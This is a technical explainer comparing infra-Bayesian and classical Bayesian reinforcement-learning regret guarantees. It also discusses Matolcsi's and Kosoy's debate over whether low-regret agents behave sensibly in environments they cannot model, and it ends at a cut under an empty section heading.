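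The typical number of delegations grows only as (1−γ)^(−1/4). Increasing the effective horizon from 10,000 steps to 100 million multiplies it by 10.

The constants are large. The theorem first bounds the average regret over the N hypotheses, and turning this into a bound for each one costs a factor of N, because each has a prior weight of 1/N. In the final bound, the coefficient of (1−γ)^(1/4) is proportional to

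( N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t + 1) )^(1/4)

where A is the number of actions and t measures the cost of mistakes from which the agent can recover. With 16 hypotheses, 4 actions, ε = 0.1 and t = 9, and with the theorem's unspecified constant set to 1, the bound becomes informative only at an effective horizon of about 6.5 billion steps. Doubling the number of hypotheses multiplies this by about 80.

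The algorithm is not anytime, because T and η depend on γ. The bound also assumes realizability, meaning that one of the N hypotheses describes both the world and the adviser exactly. Requiring an adviser that can recognize every trap is also a strong assumption, especially in situations that no human has encountered.

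## How do the guarantees compare with classical Bayesian reinforcement learning?

The best-studied Bayesian learning algorithm for MDPs is *posterior sampling*, which adapts an idea that Thompson proposed in 1933. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, analyze a version for episodes of H steps. The agent starts with a prior over MDPs and does the following in each episode:

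1. Draw one MDP at random according to the current posterior weights.
2. Find the best policy for that MDP by backward induction.
3. Follow this policy for the whole episode.
4. Update the weights by Bayes' rule.

Suppose that running a machine hard breaks it with a fixed probability of either 0.1 or 0.5, and that the agent currently thinks 0.1 is 80% likely to be the right value. The agent then plans as if the value were 0.1 in 80% of episodes and 0.5 in the other 20%. In general, it chooses each plan with the probability it assigns to that plan being the best.

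A policy that maximized expected reward under the prior would do at least as well on average, but computing one is intractable except in toy problems. Posterior sampling only has to solve one known MDP per episode.

### How the classical bounds work

The proof assumes that nature drew the true MDP from the agent's prior. Given everything the agent has seen, the true MDP and the sampled MDP then have the same probability distribution, so the best achievable reward is the same in both on average. The expected regret of an episode is therefore

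E[ value of π in the sampled MDP − value of π in the true MDP ]

where π is the policy that the agent follows. The agent sees what happens under π, so it gathers data exactly where a difference between the two MDPs would cost it reward.

After n tries of an action in a state, the estimated probabilities of the S possible next states are off by about √(S/n) in total. An error can change the later reward by up to H times its size. If T time steps are spread over S·A pairs of states and actions, the sum of 1/√n over all visits is at most about 2√(SAT). The total regret is then of order H · √S · √(SAT), or

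Õ( HS · √(AT) )

This is the 2013 bound, which Osband and colleagues write as Õ(τS√(AT)), where τ is the episode length and the reward at each step is between 0 and 1.

Most earlier algorithms with such guarantees were optimistic, like IUCB. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that the Bayes regret of posterior sampling is at most about twice the regret bound of any optimistic algorithm with a standard proof. They also explain why posterior sampling often does better in experiments. Suppose the first step of an episode leads to one of S states with equal probability, and each state gives a reward of 0 or 1. An algorithm that is optimistic about each state separately acts as if all its estimates were too low, which can exaggerate the total uncertainty by a factor of √S. Posterior sampling draws values that are too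 high for some states and too low for others, so the errors mostly cancel.

Osband and Van Roy used this insight to reduce the bound to Õ(H√(SAT)), but only for priors with an independent Dirichlet distribution for each state and action.

### The price of information

Russo and Van Roy's *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014) takes another route to such bounds. For each round t, the *information ratio* is

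Γ_t = (expected regret in round t)² / (information gained in round t about which action is best)

*Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes it as roughly the cost per bit of what the agent learns. The total information that the agent can gain is at most the entropy of its initial beliefs about the best action A*. If Γ_t never exceeds Γ, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the total regret over T rounds by

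√( Γ · Entropy(A*) · T )

In a linear bandit with d dimensions, Γ is at most d/2 when rewards are between 0 and 1. If d is 10 and there are 1,000 arms, each equally likely to be the best, the entropy is ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 and the bound for 10,000 rounds is about 590. If the prior instead gives one arm a 99% chance of being the best and divides the rest equally, the entropy is about 0.125 and the bound falls to about 80. A uniform bound would be the same in both cases because it does not depend on the prior.

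With a continuum of arms, the entropy can be infinite. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) therefore counts only the information needed to find a nearly optimal arm. This gives a bound of order d√(T log T) regardless of the number of arms. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling with Infinite Action Spaces* (2025) proves the same rate with better constants inside the logarithm.

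A vague prior need not cost much either. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) gives a bound with two parts,

Õ( σd√T + dr√V )

where σ is the size of the noise, r limits the length of the arm vectors, and V is the sum of the prior variances. Only the first part grows with T. For d = 10, σ = r = 1 and 10,000 rounds, it is 1,000, ignoring logarithms. A prior with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction adds about 32, and one that is ten times as wide adds about 320.

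### The sharp rate for episodes

*Improved Bayesian Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling in Reinforcement Learning* (Moradipari, Pedramfar et al., 2023) extends the information ratio to MDPs whose probabilities can differ from step to step. Its regret bound over K episodes is of order λH√(SAK), where λ measures how much the optimal value varies between states and is at most H+1. The bound holds only when K is large enough and the prior treats the steps of an episode as independent.

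Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, remove these conditions. For any prior over MDPs, unmodified posterior sampling has a Bayes regret of at most

Õ( √(SAH³K) + S²AH² )

The first term matches the best possible rate for the hardest priors, apart from logarithms.

The main obstacle was that a sampled MDP may overestimate the probability of the same states whose value it overestimates. Ruling this out for every possible set of values costs a factor of √S. Goo and Hong compare both MDPs with the observed frequencies p̂. If P and V are the true transition probabilities and optimal values, and P′ and V′ are the sampled ones, then

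(P′ − P)V′ = (P′ − p̂)V′ + (p̂ − P)V + (p̂ − P)(V′ − V)

The first two terms pair each MDP with its own values, so ordinary statistical bounds apply to them. Only the last term needs a bound that introduces an extra factor, and this term shrinks as the sampled values approach the true ones. The extra factor therefore appears in the part of the regret bound that does not grow with K.

These results hold for any prior, but only on average over that prior. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that posterior sampling may still learn slowly in some hard MDPs. Dividing the Bayes regret by the prior probability of the true MDP can bound the regret in that MDP, but a Dirichlet prior gives every individual MDP probability zero, so this gives no bound. According to *Towards instance-dependent regret optimality in Episodic MDPs with Posterior Sampling* (Boone, Kone and colleagues,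 2026), nobody has proved a worst-case regret bound for unmodified posterior sampling in MDPs. Optimistic variants do have optimal worst-case bounds.

Boone and colleagues modify the algorithm differently. If the best policy for the sampled MDP is also optimal for the agent's current estimates, the agent follows the policy chosen from those estimates. Otherwise it follows a fixed exploration policy for one episode. The regret then grows only as log K in any MDP with a unique optimal policy, with a constant that depends on the MDP. Kosoy's bound for IUCB with a gap between arms is the nearest infra-Bayesian counterpart.

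### Worlds that never restart

In a communicating MDP with S states and A actions, let D be the average number of steps that the fastest policy takes to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this number is largest. Every algorithm has regret of at least roughly √(DSAN) over N steps in some such MDP. Later work replaced D with the *span*, the largest difference that the starting state makes to long-run total reward. The span is at most D when rewards are between 0 and 1.

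*Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (Boone and Zhang, 2024) gave the first polynomial-time algorithm that achieves the optimal rate, √(span · SAN), without knowing the span in advance. But its bound reaches this rate only after about span¹⁰ · S⁴⁰ · A²⁰ steps. For 10 states, 4 actions and a span of 10, that is about 10^62 steps. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* reduces this to span² · S³ · A, or 400,000 steps in the same example, ignoring constants and logarithms.

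*Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) gives an algorithm whose long-run regret in a fixed MDP M is about K(M) · log N, where K(M) is the smallest constant that any reasonable algorithm can achieve in M.

Bayesian results for these worlds are somewhat weaker. In *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments* (2022), the agent draws a new MDP at random times instead of at the start of each episode. The regret is at most Õ(τS√(AN)), where τ here is the time needed to estimate a policy's average reward. For discounted MDPs, *EUBRL* (2025) gives a Bayesian algorithm with nearly optimal regret for a suitable class of priors. This regret is measured only against the best policy from the agent's current state.

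The infra-Bayesian guarantees are weakest here relative to the classical ones. Dividing experience into blocks gives regret of order N^(4/5), compared with √N for ordinary MDPs. It is not known whether nature's hidden choices make a rate worse than √N unavoidable.

### The two theories side by side

Most infra-Bayesian bounds hold for every law in the class and use no prior, so their closest classical counterparts are worst-case bounds rather than Bayesian ones. In this respect they are stronger than the guarantees for posterior sampling, because a bound that holds for every law also limits the Bayes regret for every prior.

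The table therefore has separate columns for the two classical traditions. T is the number of rounds or episodes, and rewards are scaled so that the total reward in an episode is at most about 1. The table omits constants and logarithms.

| | Posterior sampling | Classical worst-case theory | Infra-Bayesian theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hypothesis is | an environment | an environment | a law |
| What must be true | nature drew the environment from the prior | the environment is in the class | some law in the class is true |
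| Benchmark | best policy for the environment | best policy for the environment | maximin value of the true law |
| Regret bound holds | on average over the prior | for every hypothesis | for every law |
| Linear bandits | d√T | d√T | D_Z · √(D_W · T), times a factor for the geometry |
| MDPs with episodes | √(HSAT) | √(HSAT) | H · √(S³AT) |
| Lower bound for episodes | √(HSAT) for the worst prior | √(HSAT) | √(HSAT) |
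| Efficient algorithms | yes, if sampling from the posterior is easy | yes | √T for a special case of linear laws; T^(2/3) for episodes |

For linear bandits, the extra generality barely weakens the guarantee. An ordinary linear bandit fixes the mean reward of each arm, and Kosoy and Pathak turn it into a law by allowing every reward distribution with that mean. The maximin value of each arm is then its mean, so regret is the same under both definitions. With one equation and favorable geometry, the infra-Bayesian bound grows as d√T, like the classical one, even though nature can change the noise from round to round.

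In the episodic setting, dividing Goo and Hong's bound by H puts it on the same scale as the table. With 10 states, 10 steps and 4 actions, the classical rate is then 20√T and Appel and Kosoy's is about 630√T. Limiting the average regret to 0.01 takes about 4 million episodes at the classical rate and about 4 billion at Appel and Kosoy's.

This comparison gives both agents the same number of states, which may be unfair to the infra-Bayesian agent, because a law can describe the same world with fewer. In the earlier example of a machine with a thousand levels of wear, a classical agent that tracks the wear needs 1,001 states, including the broken one. With two actions and 10 steps, its rate is about 140√T. A law that merges all the working states has two states, and its rate is 40√T. To bring the average regret down to 0.1, the classical agent needs about 2 million episodes and the infra-Bayesian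 agent about 160,000. By these bounds, merging speeds up learning whenever the full model has more than H · S³ states, where S is the number left after merging. In this example, the threshold is 80 states.

The infra-Bayesian agent has an easier target, though, because it only has to match the guarantee under the merged law. If running the machine hard is in fact nearly always safe, only the classical agent is guaranteed to learn to exploit this.

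### What carries over and what does not

The √T rates carry over to linear laws and to the episodic setting. In both theories, if a countable class is learnable, an optimal policy for a suitable prior learns it.

The close match between general upper and lower bounds does not carry over. For laws, the two can differ by a power of T.

Posterior sampling does not carry over either. An agent could draw a law at random and follow the best policy for it, but Bayes' rule does not determine how to update the weights afterwards. If a law lets nature choose a chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6 on each flip, three heads in a row can have any probability from 0.064 to 0.216. The probability is 0.125 for a fair coin, so the same flips could count for or against the law.

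The classical proof would fail even with suitable weights, because it requires the true hypothesis and the sampled one to have the same distribution. Here, several laws can be true at once, and the prior does not determine how nature behaves. E2D gets its weights from a prediction market instead, but solving its minimax problem in each round takes far more computation than planning for a single MDP.

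### Other ways to relax realizability

Infra-Bayesianism is one of several approaches to learning when no hypothesis describes the world exactly. Appel and Kosoy give a useful example for comparing them, a household robot that cleans, cooks and moves objects around people. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's movements and the objects fairly well. Only a set of probability distributions can describe the people's behavior, which may depend on what the robot did earlier.

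One approach keeps ordinary hypotheses and adds a linear error term, of order εT, to the regret bound, where ε is the distance from the true environment to the nearest hypothesis. The average regret may never fall below about ε. According to Appel and Kosoy, such results typically need a model that is nearly right in every state, while realistic approximations tend to fail outside certain regions. The robot, for example, would need a single model of people that is almost correct in all situations. Most of the results also concern model-free methods, which learn the values of actions without modeling the environment.

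A law can allow a different error for each of a model's predictions. Suppose a model predicts a success rate of 0.6 for arm a, accurate to within 0.01, and 0.7 for arm b, accurate only to within 0.3. A single error figure for the whole model has to be 0.3. The law that requires at least 0.59 from a and at least 0.4 from b is true, and an agent with low regret against it is guaranteed about 0.59 per round. The model's error lowers the maximin value instead of adding to the regret, and only the error for arm a matters, since the guarantee comes from that arm.

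**Adversarial MDPs.** Another approach lets nature choose a new MDP for every episode and measures hindsight regret. The people around the robot could then behave differently each day, as long as some MDP in the class describes each day exactly. *On the Complexity of Adversarial Decision Making* (Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2022) proves that the difficulty of this problem depends on the DEC of the class of all mixtures of the original hypotheses. Mixtures matter because nature can draw a hypothesis at random in each episode, so that the learner faces a mixture.

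Adversarial bandits remain tractable because a mixture of bandits is another bandit. A mixture of MDPs is usually not an MDP, because earlier events in an episode are evidence about which MDP was drawn. The decision-estimation coefficient (DEC) can then become exponentially larger, which is consistent with the combination lock example.

A compromise is to fix the transition probabilities and let only the rewards change. For this case, Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs*, develop a new version of the DEC that uses information gain instead of optimism to drive exploration. They prove the first regret bounds for model-free learners that observe only the rewards they receive, for several broad classes of MDPs. The estimation term in these bounds depends on the number of possible value functions rather than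 the number of models. The rewards must be a linear function of known features.

For the robot, this would mean people can change their minds about which chores matter, but cannot start getting in its way in new ways. Where the assumption holds, hindsight regret gives a better guarantee than maximin regret, because the best fixed policy in hindsight earns at least as much as the policy with the best guarantee.

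**Smoothed adversaries.** Nature can also be limited to distributions that give no outcome more than 1/σ times its probability under a fixed reference distribution. If the reference distribution makes 1,000 outcomes equally likely and σ = 0.1, nature can give each outcome a probability of at most 1%. Kosoy and Pathak point out that these distributions form a credal set, so a smoothed adversary is a special case of nature. But the learner knows this set from the start, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent has to learn which credal sets are right. Work on smoothed adversaries also measures regret in hindsight.

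In research on robust MDPs where agents train in a nominal environment, each credal set is usually a ball around the nominal probabilities. A household robot would need a simulated household that its hypotheses can describe exactly, and real people's behavior would have to stay within a chosen distance of the simulated people's behavior.

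## Do low-regret agents behave sensibly in environments they cannot model?

In the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy describes infra-Bayesianism as a theory made to solve the problem of non-realizability. The regret bounds help solve that problem only if an agent with low regret on a class of laws also avoids acting foolishly in worlds that no law in the class fully describes. Matolcsi tests this with a series of small examples in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*.

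### A classical policy that fails on a simple pattern

Suppose action X always gives a reward of 1 and action Y always gives 0. After each action the agent also sees a 0 or a 1, which has no effect on its reward. The agent's hypotheses are ordinary bandits, so each one assigns a fixed probability to seeing a 1 after each action. Playing Y is never sensible because it is a *dominated* action, meaning that another action gives more reward whatever the agent observes.

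Suppose a policy starts with Y and keeps playing it as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1. When the pattern first breaks, the policy switches to X forever. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, the pattern continues each round with probability one half, so the policy plays Y only twice on average. Across all bandits, that average is never above about 2.2. The policy's total regret is therefore at most about 2.2 over any number of rounds, which is far better than a bound of order √T. But in an environment where the observations always alternate, the policy plays Y forever and earns nothing.

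The regret bound permits this because it weights each mistake by the probability of the history in which the agent makes it. Under every bandit, a long alternating history is so improbable that the agent's behavior after it barely affects its regret. A faster rate would not rule out this policy, since it already has almost no regret.

The pattern can be approximate. Another of Matolcsi's policies plays Y as long as, in the first n observations, the numbers of 0s and 1s differ by at most √n and the same observation occurs twice in a row at most √n times. After 10,000 rounds it allows 100 such repeats, whereas a fair coin would produce about 5,000. The policy still learns every bandit, but it fails in any environment where the observations alternate between 0 and 1 with only occasional repeats.

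Adding hypotheses with states removes this failure, because a two-state machine can produce the alternating sequence. But the policy can then fail on a different sequence, such as Matolcsi's example, which has a 1 at every square-free position and a 0 everywhere else. A number is square-free if no square larger than 1 divides it, so the 1s are at positions 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 10 and so on. No machine with finitely many states is likely to produce this sequence for long.

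If the fatal sequence were a random string, the agent would almost certainly never encounter it. The danger comes from sequences that arise naturally in the true environment but are extremely improbable under every hypothesis the agent has.

The examples show that low regret within a class does not guarantee reasonable behavior outside it. Matolcsi admits that they feel contrived, since it is hard to see why training would produce a policy with exactly this flaw.

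Bayes-optimal policies do somewhat better. Suppose the agent knows its environment is *oblivious*, meaning that its actions do not affect what it observes. Suppose also that at least one of its hypotheses gives every finite sequence nonzero probability. A Bayes-optimal policy then never plays a dominated action, because replacing that action with the one that dominates it would raise expected reward after any history. The argument fails if some hypotheses allow actions to influence observations.

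### The same failure with infra-bandits

In this first example, X guarantees a reward of 1 per round under the law that allows every sequence of observations. That law allows the alternating sequence, on which the policy gets 0. The policy's regret against the law is therefore 1 per round, so no agent that learns a class containing the law can behave this way.

The failure returns when the observations affect the reward. Suppose each 0 gives a reward of 10, each 1 gives nothing, and playing X adds 1 as before. Each law now restricts the probability of a 1 to an interval from a to b, whichever action the agent takes. Always playing X is the best policy under every such law, and it guarantees an expected reward of 11 − 10b per round.

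The policy that plays Y on alternating sequences still has almost no regret. To keep the pattern going, nature must produce a 0 in every second round. Each 0 gives the agent 10, while playing Y loses it only 1 per round. A hostile nature with enough control to sustain the pattern would instead produce 1s every time. Its best option is to produce as many 1s as the law allows and let the pattern break, so the total regret is again at most about 2.2.

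In the alternating environment, the policy earns 5 per round when it could have earned 6. Its behavior is as foolish as before, and low maximin regret on this class does not rule it out.

Matolcsi's argument treats always playing X as the best policy, which need not hold if a law has separate intervals for X and Y. For example, if X always produces observation 0 and Y can produce either observation, X guarantees 11 and a policy that stays with Y has high regret. But the failure returns if the policy also tries X in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and switches to an ordinary learning strategy as soon as any observation breaks the pattern. This policy learns every infra-bandit with two actions and two observations, and it still plays Y in nearly every round of the alternating environment.

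### How a richer law removes the failure

Suppose the rewards are the same, and an agent that has learned a class of laws with finitely many states meets the square-free sequence. No law in the class describes the whole sequence, but the class may contain a law that forces a 0 at every position divisible by 4 or 9 and leaves the other positions open. This law is true of the sequence because no number divisible by 4 or 9 is square-free.

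Under this law, nature can put a 1 at two thirds of all positions, because

1 − 1/4 − 1/9 + 1/36 = 2/3

An agent that always plays X is therefore guaranteed 1 + 10/3, or about 4.33 per round. The share of square-free numbers is 6/π², or about 0.608, so the square-free sequence contains slightly fewer 1s than the law permits. If the agent plays Y on that sequence, it earns only about 3.92 per round.

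Nature would therefore gain by producing the square-free sequence, since it gives up about 0.59 per round in extra 0s but the agent loses 1 per round by playing Y. The policy's regret against the law is about 0.41 per round, so an agent that has learned the law cannot have this flaw, even though the law describes the sequence only in part.

A weaker law would not be enough. If the law forces a 0 only at every fourth position, nature can put 1s at three quarters of the positions, and the guarantee is 3.5. An agent that plays Y on the square-free sequence earns more than that, so it has no regret.

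These cases follow a general rule. Let u be the average reward of a sensible policy in the true environment, and v the highest guarantee that any true law in the class gives. Low regret ensures an average reward of about v. It therefore rules out a mistake that costs c per round if

u − v < c

The difference u − v is the part of the agent's reward that no law in the class accounts for. The table uses c = 1 throughout.

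| Environment | Best true law in the class | v | u − v | Failure ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | everything open | 1 | 5 | no |
| Alternating | 0 at every odd position | 6 | 0 | yes |
| Square-free | 0 at every fourth position | 3.5 | 1.42 | no |
| Square-free | 0 at multiples of 4 and 9 | 4.33 | 0.59 | yes |
| Square-free | at least 33 zeros in every 100 positions | 4.3 | 0.62 | yes |

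The last law works without mentioning squares or identifying any position, because a law's usefulness depends on how much of the agent's reward it explains, not on whether it captures the pattern a person would notice.

The rule is hard to satisfy when the stakes are unequal. Suppose that each 0 is worth 100 instead of 10, while playing Y still reduces the reward by 1. The law about multiples of 4 and 9 then leaves 5.9 per round unexplained, and this has to drop below 1. A law of the same form achieves that only if it covers the squares of the first seven primes, up to 17², and its pattern of forced 0s repeats only every 260 billion steps. More generally, if an agent's laws account for 99% of its reward, it can have low regret and still make mistakes that lose less than the remaining 1%.

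According to Matolcsi, the main hope of infra-Bayesian learning is that a fairly narrow class of laws could be small enough for an agent to represent and still approximate every environment the agent is likely to meet. Matolcsi doubts that anyone will prove a meaningful result of this kind, and suspects that the laws would have to be too detailed to be feasible.

Kosoy is more optimistic and thinks it natural to assume that a prior can be both rich and tractable. One candidate is a bounded version of the Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. Kosoy says it is intractable only because P ≠ NP (unproven but widely believed), and that this seems a fragile reason. Kosoy also argues that deep learning, a simple method that works across many domains, suggests that such a prior exists. The argument is reasonable, but it does not show that the laws in a tractable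 prior would explain enough of an agent's reward.

### Getting the total right for the wrong reasons

Matolcsi's follow-up essay *A very non-technical explanation of the basics of infra-Bayesianism* (2023) gives a version in which the agent only predicts. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each correct guess of the next observation, and the observations again follow the square-free sequence.

A classical agent can have low regret on every finite-state machine and still guess wrong at every position of this sequence. An infra-Bayesian agent that has learned the law forcing a 0 at every fourth position must guess right at least about a quarter of the time in the long run. But it need not be right at those positions. An agent that always guesses 1 gets them all wrong, but it is right about 61% of the time overall and so has no regret against the law. A person who noticed only that the multiples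 of 4 and 9 are 0 could guess 0 there and 1 elsewhere, and would be right about 94% of the time.

Matolcsi finds the result only moderately satisfying, because it would be more natural for the agent to learn the regularity itself. Kosoy replied that there is a good reason not to require this, since a wrong guess at a fourth position might make other observations easier to guess, and an agent should be judged by how well it achieves its goals overall. This is a fair defense of using total reward as the standard, but it does not apply here, because wrong guesses in this environment have no such benefit.

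### False promises in Morse code

Matolcsi's next example shows that an unlucky prior can mislead even infra-Bayes-optimal policies, although they satisfy a stronger condition than low regret. The example starts with the classical case.

The rewards are the same as before: 10 for each 0, and 1 for playing X. The environment is oblivious, but the agent does not know this. After some time, it notices that its observations spell out, in Morse code, a promise of a thousand 0s if it plays Y until round 1,000. The agent complies, but the reward never comes. It then receives an apology and a promise of ten thousand 0s if it plays Y until round 10,000, and so on.

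Whether the agent keeps complying depends on its prior. Suppose the prior gives substantial weight, for each n, to a hypothesis under which the messages continue until round 10ⁿ and the agent then gets the promised reward. Suppose also that every other hypothesis makes the messages very unlikely. Then each time a new message appears, the agent gives the promise a probability of at least one half.

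At round t, playing Y costs 1 now, in return for a chance of at least one half of a reward of 10 at about round 10t. This looks worthwhile as long as 5γ^(9t) > 1, or roughly

t < (ln 5)/9 · 1/(1−γ) ≈ 0.18/(1−γ)

At γ = 0.9999, the agent plays Y for about the first 1,800 rounds, which carry 16% of the total weight. A more patient agent plays Y for longer, so the share of the weight stays the same. No hypothesis in the class is a trap, because each promise concerns a fixed number of rounds. The class is learnable and the agent is Bayes-optimal, but the environment with the false promises is not in the class.

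An infra-Bayes-optimal agent can fall for the same trick. Suppose its prior favors laws that force nature to send the messages and keep the promises. Under laws that don't constrain the observations, a hostile nature would produce only 1s, so it would not send messages in Morse code, which contains 0s. Once a message appears, the agent's decision therefore depends almost entirely on the laws under which the promise is true.

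A more natural prior may avoid the problem. Under a prior that favors simplicity, a message and its opposite should be about equally likely to be true. Matolcsi cites a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane on a related prediction task, in which every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits can follow any pattern, even one that no computer could produce. A predictor with a normalized Solomonoff prior becomes nearly certain of the even bits, whatever messages the odd bits contain. They left open what happens if each even bit is 0 with 80% probability. Matolcsi was also unsure whether the result extends to agents that pursue rewards, since a large promised reward can outweigh a small probability.

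The simplicity prior would help a classical agent as much as an infra-Bayesian one, so this example does little to favor either theory.

### The hot stove

One of Matolcsi's objections concerns an agent that has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand. The agent leaves the stove alone while it is raining and other things go badly. Then the sun comes out and the agent finds a coin in its pocket. A hostile nature would never allow so much good luck just to trick the agent into one burn, so the agent has no plan for this situation and no reason to avoid the stove.

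Suppose a burn reduces reward by 1 and each day's weather adds between 0 and 3. The law requires every touch to burn and leaves the weather open, so an agent that never touches the stove is guaranteed at least 0 per day. An agent that touches it once on every day of perfect sunshine earns 2 on those days and at least 0 on the others. It has no regret against the law, even if the sun shines every day and it burns its hand daily, because the sunshine adds 3 per day that the law does not guarantee, which more than offsets the burn.

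Matolcsi calls the story somewhat unfair, because a law that explains most of the good weather would remove the problem. An obvious remedy, adding a law that reliably sets a lower bound on the average value of everything the agent has not modeled, is unavailable because such a law would have to depend on γ, which is not allowed.

### Kosoy's replies

Kosoy replied in the comments that the story gets the agent's reasons wrong. The agent touches the stove to test hypotheses under which touching it is sometimes good, and any agent must explore like this in order to learn. People who mixed chemicals may once have looked just as foolish, but their experiments led to fertilizers and medicines.

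Matolcsi replied that the agent in the story has finished exploring. It has been burned many times, which would normally keep it away from the stove. It seems strange that a change in the weather can void the guarantee.

Kosoy then conceded that a regret bound does not by itself stop the agent from touching the stove, but argued that natural algorithms with such bounds would behave better. An algorithm like UCB, which follows the best policy for some plausible hypothesis, would touch the stove only if doing so were worthwhile under that hypothesis.

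This reply works well for the infra-bandits above with one interval for both actions. X beats Y by 1 under each of those laws, so an algorithm that plays only actions optimal under some law never plays Y. In worlds with states, a law can have several optimal policies, and some of them behave absurdly after histories that a hostile nature would never allow. Kosoy's argument therefore assumes that the algorithm picks a reasonable optimal policy.

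To make "reasonable" precise, Kosoy proposed *robustly optimal* policies. A policy is robustly optimal for a law if it is the limit, as the noise shrinks to zero, of policies that are optimal for that law with random noise added. This resembles trembling-hand equilibrium in game theory, where players must allow for small accidental mistakes by the others. With noise, the sun sometimes comes out by chance, and a policy that then touches the stove loses reward and gains nothing. Kosoy suggested requiring a learning algorithm to converge to a robustly optimal policy for the true law, or for laws that approach it, which would be stricter than a regret bound.

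### Why the stricter requirement fails

Kosoy soon found a flaw in this proposal. Several laws can be true at once, and one may be a *refinement* of another, meaning that it allows nature only a subset of the choices the other allows. In general, no single policy is optimal for both, so an algorithm cannot converge to a policy that is optimal for every true law.

A weaker version would require that, for each true law, the agent converges to a robustly optimal policy for *some* refinement of that law. This no longer implies low regret, although one could require low regret separately. Kosoy's example shows that it also rules out too few policies. Suppose that observation p gives a reward of 1, observation q gives 0, and action b reduces the reward by 0.1 while action a leaves it unchanged. Under the law that places no constraints on the observations, the only robustly optimal policy is always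 to take a.

A policy that takes b immediately after seeing p, and a otherwise, is optimal under the open law if γ is close enough to 1, because nature would have to give the agent a reward of 1 to make it waste 0.1. The policy is not robustly optimal under that law, since p could appear by chance, but it is robustly optimal under a refinement in which taking b after p brings another p. The weaker requirement therefore allows the policy, even in a world where b never has any effect.

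A law under which nature fixes the whole sequence of observations in advance, making the environment oblivious, could avoid this. Always taking a is then the only robustly optimal policy for any refinement. But to express such a law with states, the theory needs a version of nature that cannot observe everything that happens. Kosoy guessed that the requirement would then be consistent if the agent could also randomize in ways that nature cannot observe. However, such randomization would undermine the treatment of Newcomb's problem, which relies on nature being able to predict the agent.

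Kosoy tentatively concluded that an infra-Bayesian agent may sometimes have to touch the stove. With a rich enough prior, touching it could always improve the rest of the world in some way, so the agent can never conclusively learn that touching it is harmful. Only an agent with a perfect model of its environment could stop exploring, and such an agent would never get an unexpectedly good outcome.

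### How much of the objection survives

Exploration can explain why an agent occasionally touches the stove, but it does not justify the policies in Matolcsi's examples, which play Y in nearly every round without trying to learn anything. These policies meet the regret bounds, so the bounds alone do not guarantee sensible behavior.

The objection is weaker against particular algorithms. If an agent knows its law and can see the current state, backward induction picks the action with the best guarantee in every state, including states that a hostile nature would avoid. In the example with p and q, it picks a even after p. It is harder to find a condition that ensures the same behavior for an agent that is still learning which laws are true, and Kosoy's comments leave that problem open.

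Even without such a condition, the infra-Bayesian guarantee improves on the classical one, which does not cover environments outside its class. How much protection it gives depends on u − v, and no argument by Matolcsi or Kosoy includes an estimate of that difference for a realistic environment.

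## What have experiments with an implemented agent shown?

Aryal and colleagues present their program as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. Their paper came out in May 2026 and was presented that August at the Reinforcement Learning Conference's *Finding the Frame* workshop. The agent handles only stateless problems, such as bandits, and only those with finitely many outcomes. The title's claim that infra-Bayesian agents outperform classical ones in the worst case is based on two small bandit experiments.

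### How the agent works

The program stores the agent's belief, an infradistribution, as a finite list of distributions, each with a scale λ and an offset b. It scores a plan by computing λE + b for each distribution, where E is the plan's expected reward under that distribution, and taking the lowest value. To represent a credal set, the list only has to include the set's corners.

The program can combine beliefs by averaging them with weights, as a Bayesian prior does, or by merging their lists of distributions without weights, so that the worst distribution on the merged list determines the score.

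After each observation, the program updates every distribution on the list in three steps:

1. Multiply the scale by the probability that the distribution gave to the observation.
2. Add to the offset the reward that the plan would have earned if something else had happened, weighted by the old scale and the probability of that happening.
3. Shift and rescale the whole list so that a certain reward of 0 has a score of 0 and a certain reward of 1 has a score of 1.

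For example, suppose the list contains distributions A and B, both with scale 1 and offset 0. A light comes on with probability 0.9 under A and 0.1 under B, and the plan earns 0.5 if the light stays off. When the light comes on, A gets a scale of 0.9 and an offset of 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.05. B gets a scale of 0.1 and an offset of 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.45. After the rescaling, a plan with expected rewards E_A and E_B from then on has the score

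min{ 1.8 · E_A, 0.8 + 0.2 · E_B }

The light was unlikely under B, so B now has little influence. B's value stays between 0.8 and 1 whatever the agent does, and the score depends only on A unless E_A is above about 0.44. The agent has learned from the light without assigning a probability to A or B.

If the list has only one distribution, the rescaling cancels the offset and leaves Bayes' rule. Aryal and colleagues checked this by running their agent and an ordinary Bayesian one on four two-armed bandits, with the same hypotheses and random seeds. The two agents' regret curves were identical. This is a useful check on the code, but it is not evidence for or against worst-case reasoning.

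The agent scores a fixed set of candidate policies, some of them randomized, and follows the best one. It never tries an arm just to learn about it, whereas IUCB and E2D, the algorithms with proved regret bounds, make sure that the agent tests promising arms. Greedy choice can fail even in an easy classical bandit. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives either 0.9 in every round or 0 in every round, with equal probability. The second arm's expected reward is 0.45, so a greedy agent never pulls it, and with probability 1/2 the agent gets 0.4 less in every round than it could have. The implemented agent would do the same if its belief were this ordinary prior, so no general regret bound can hold for it.

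### Two arms with known intervals

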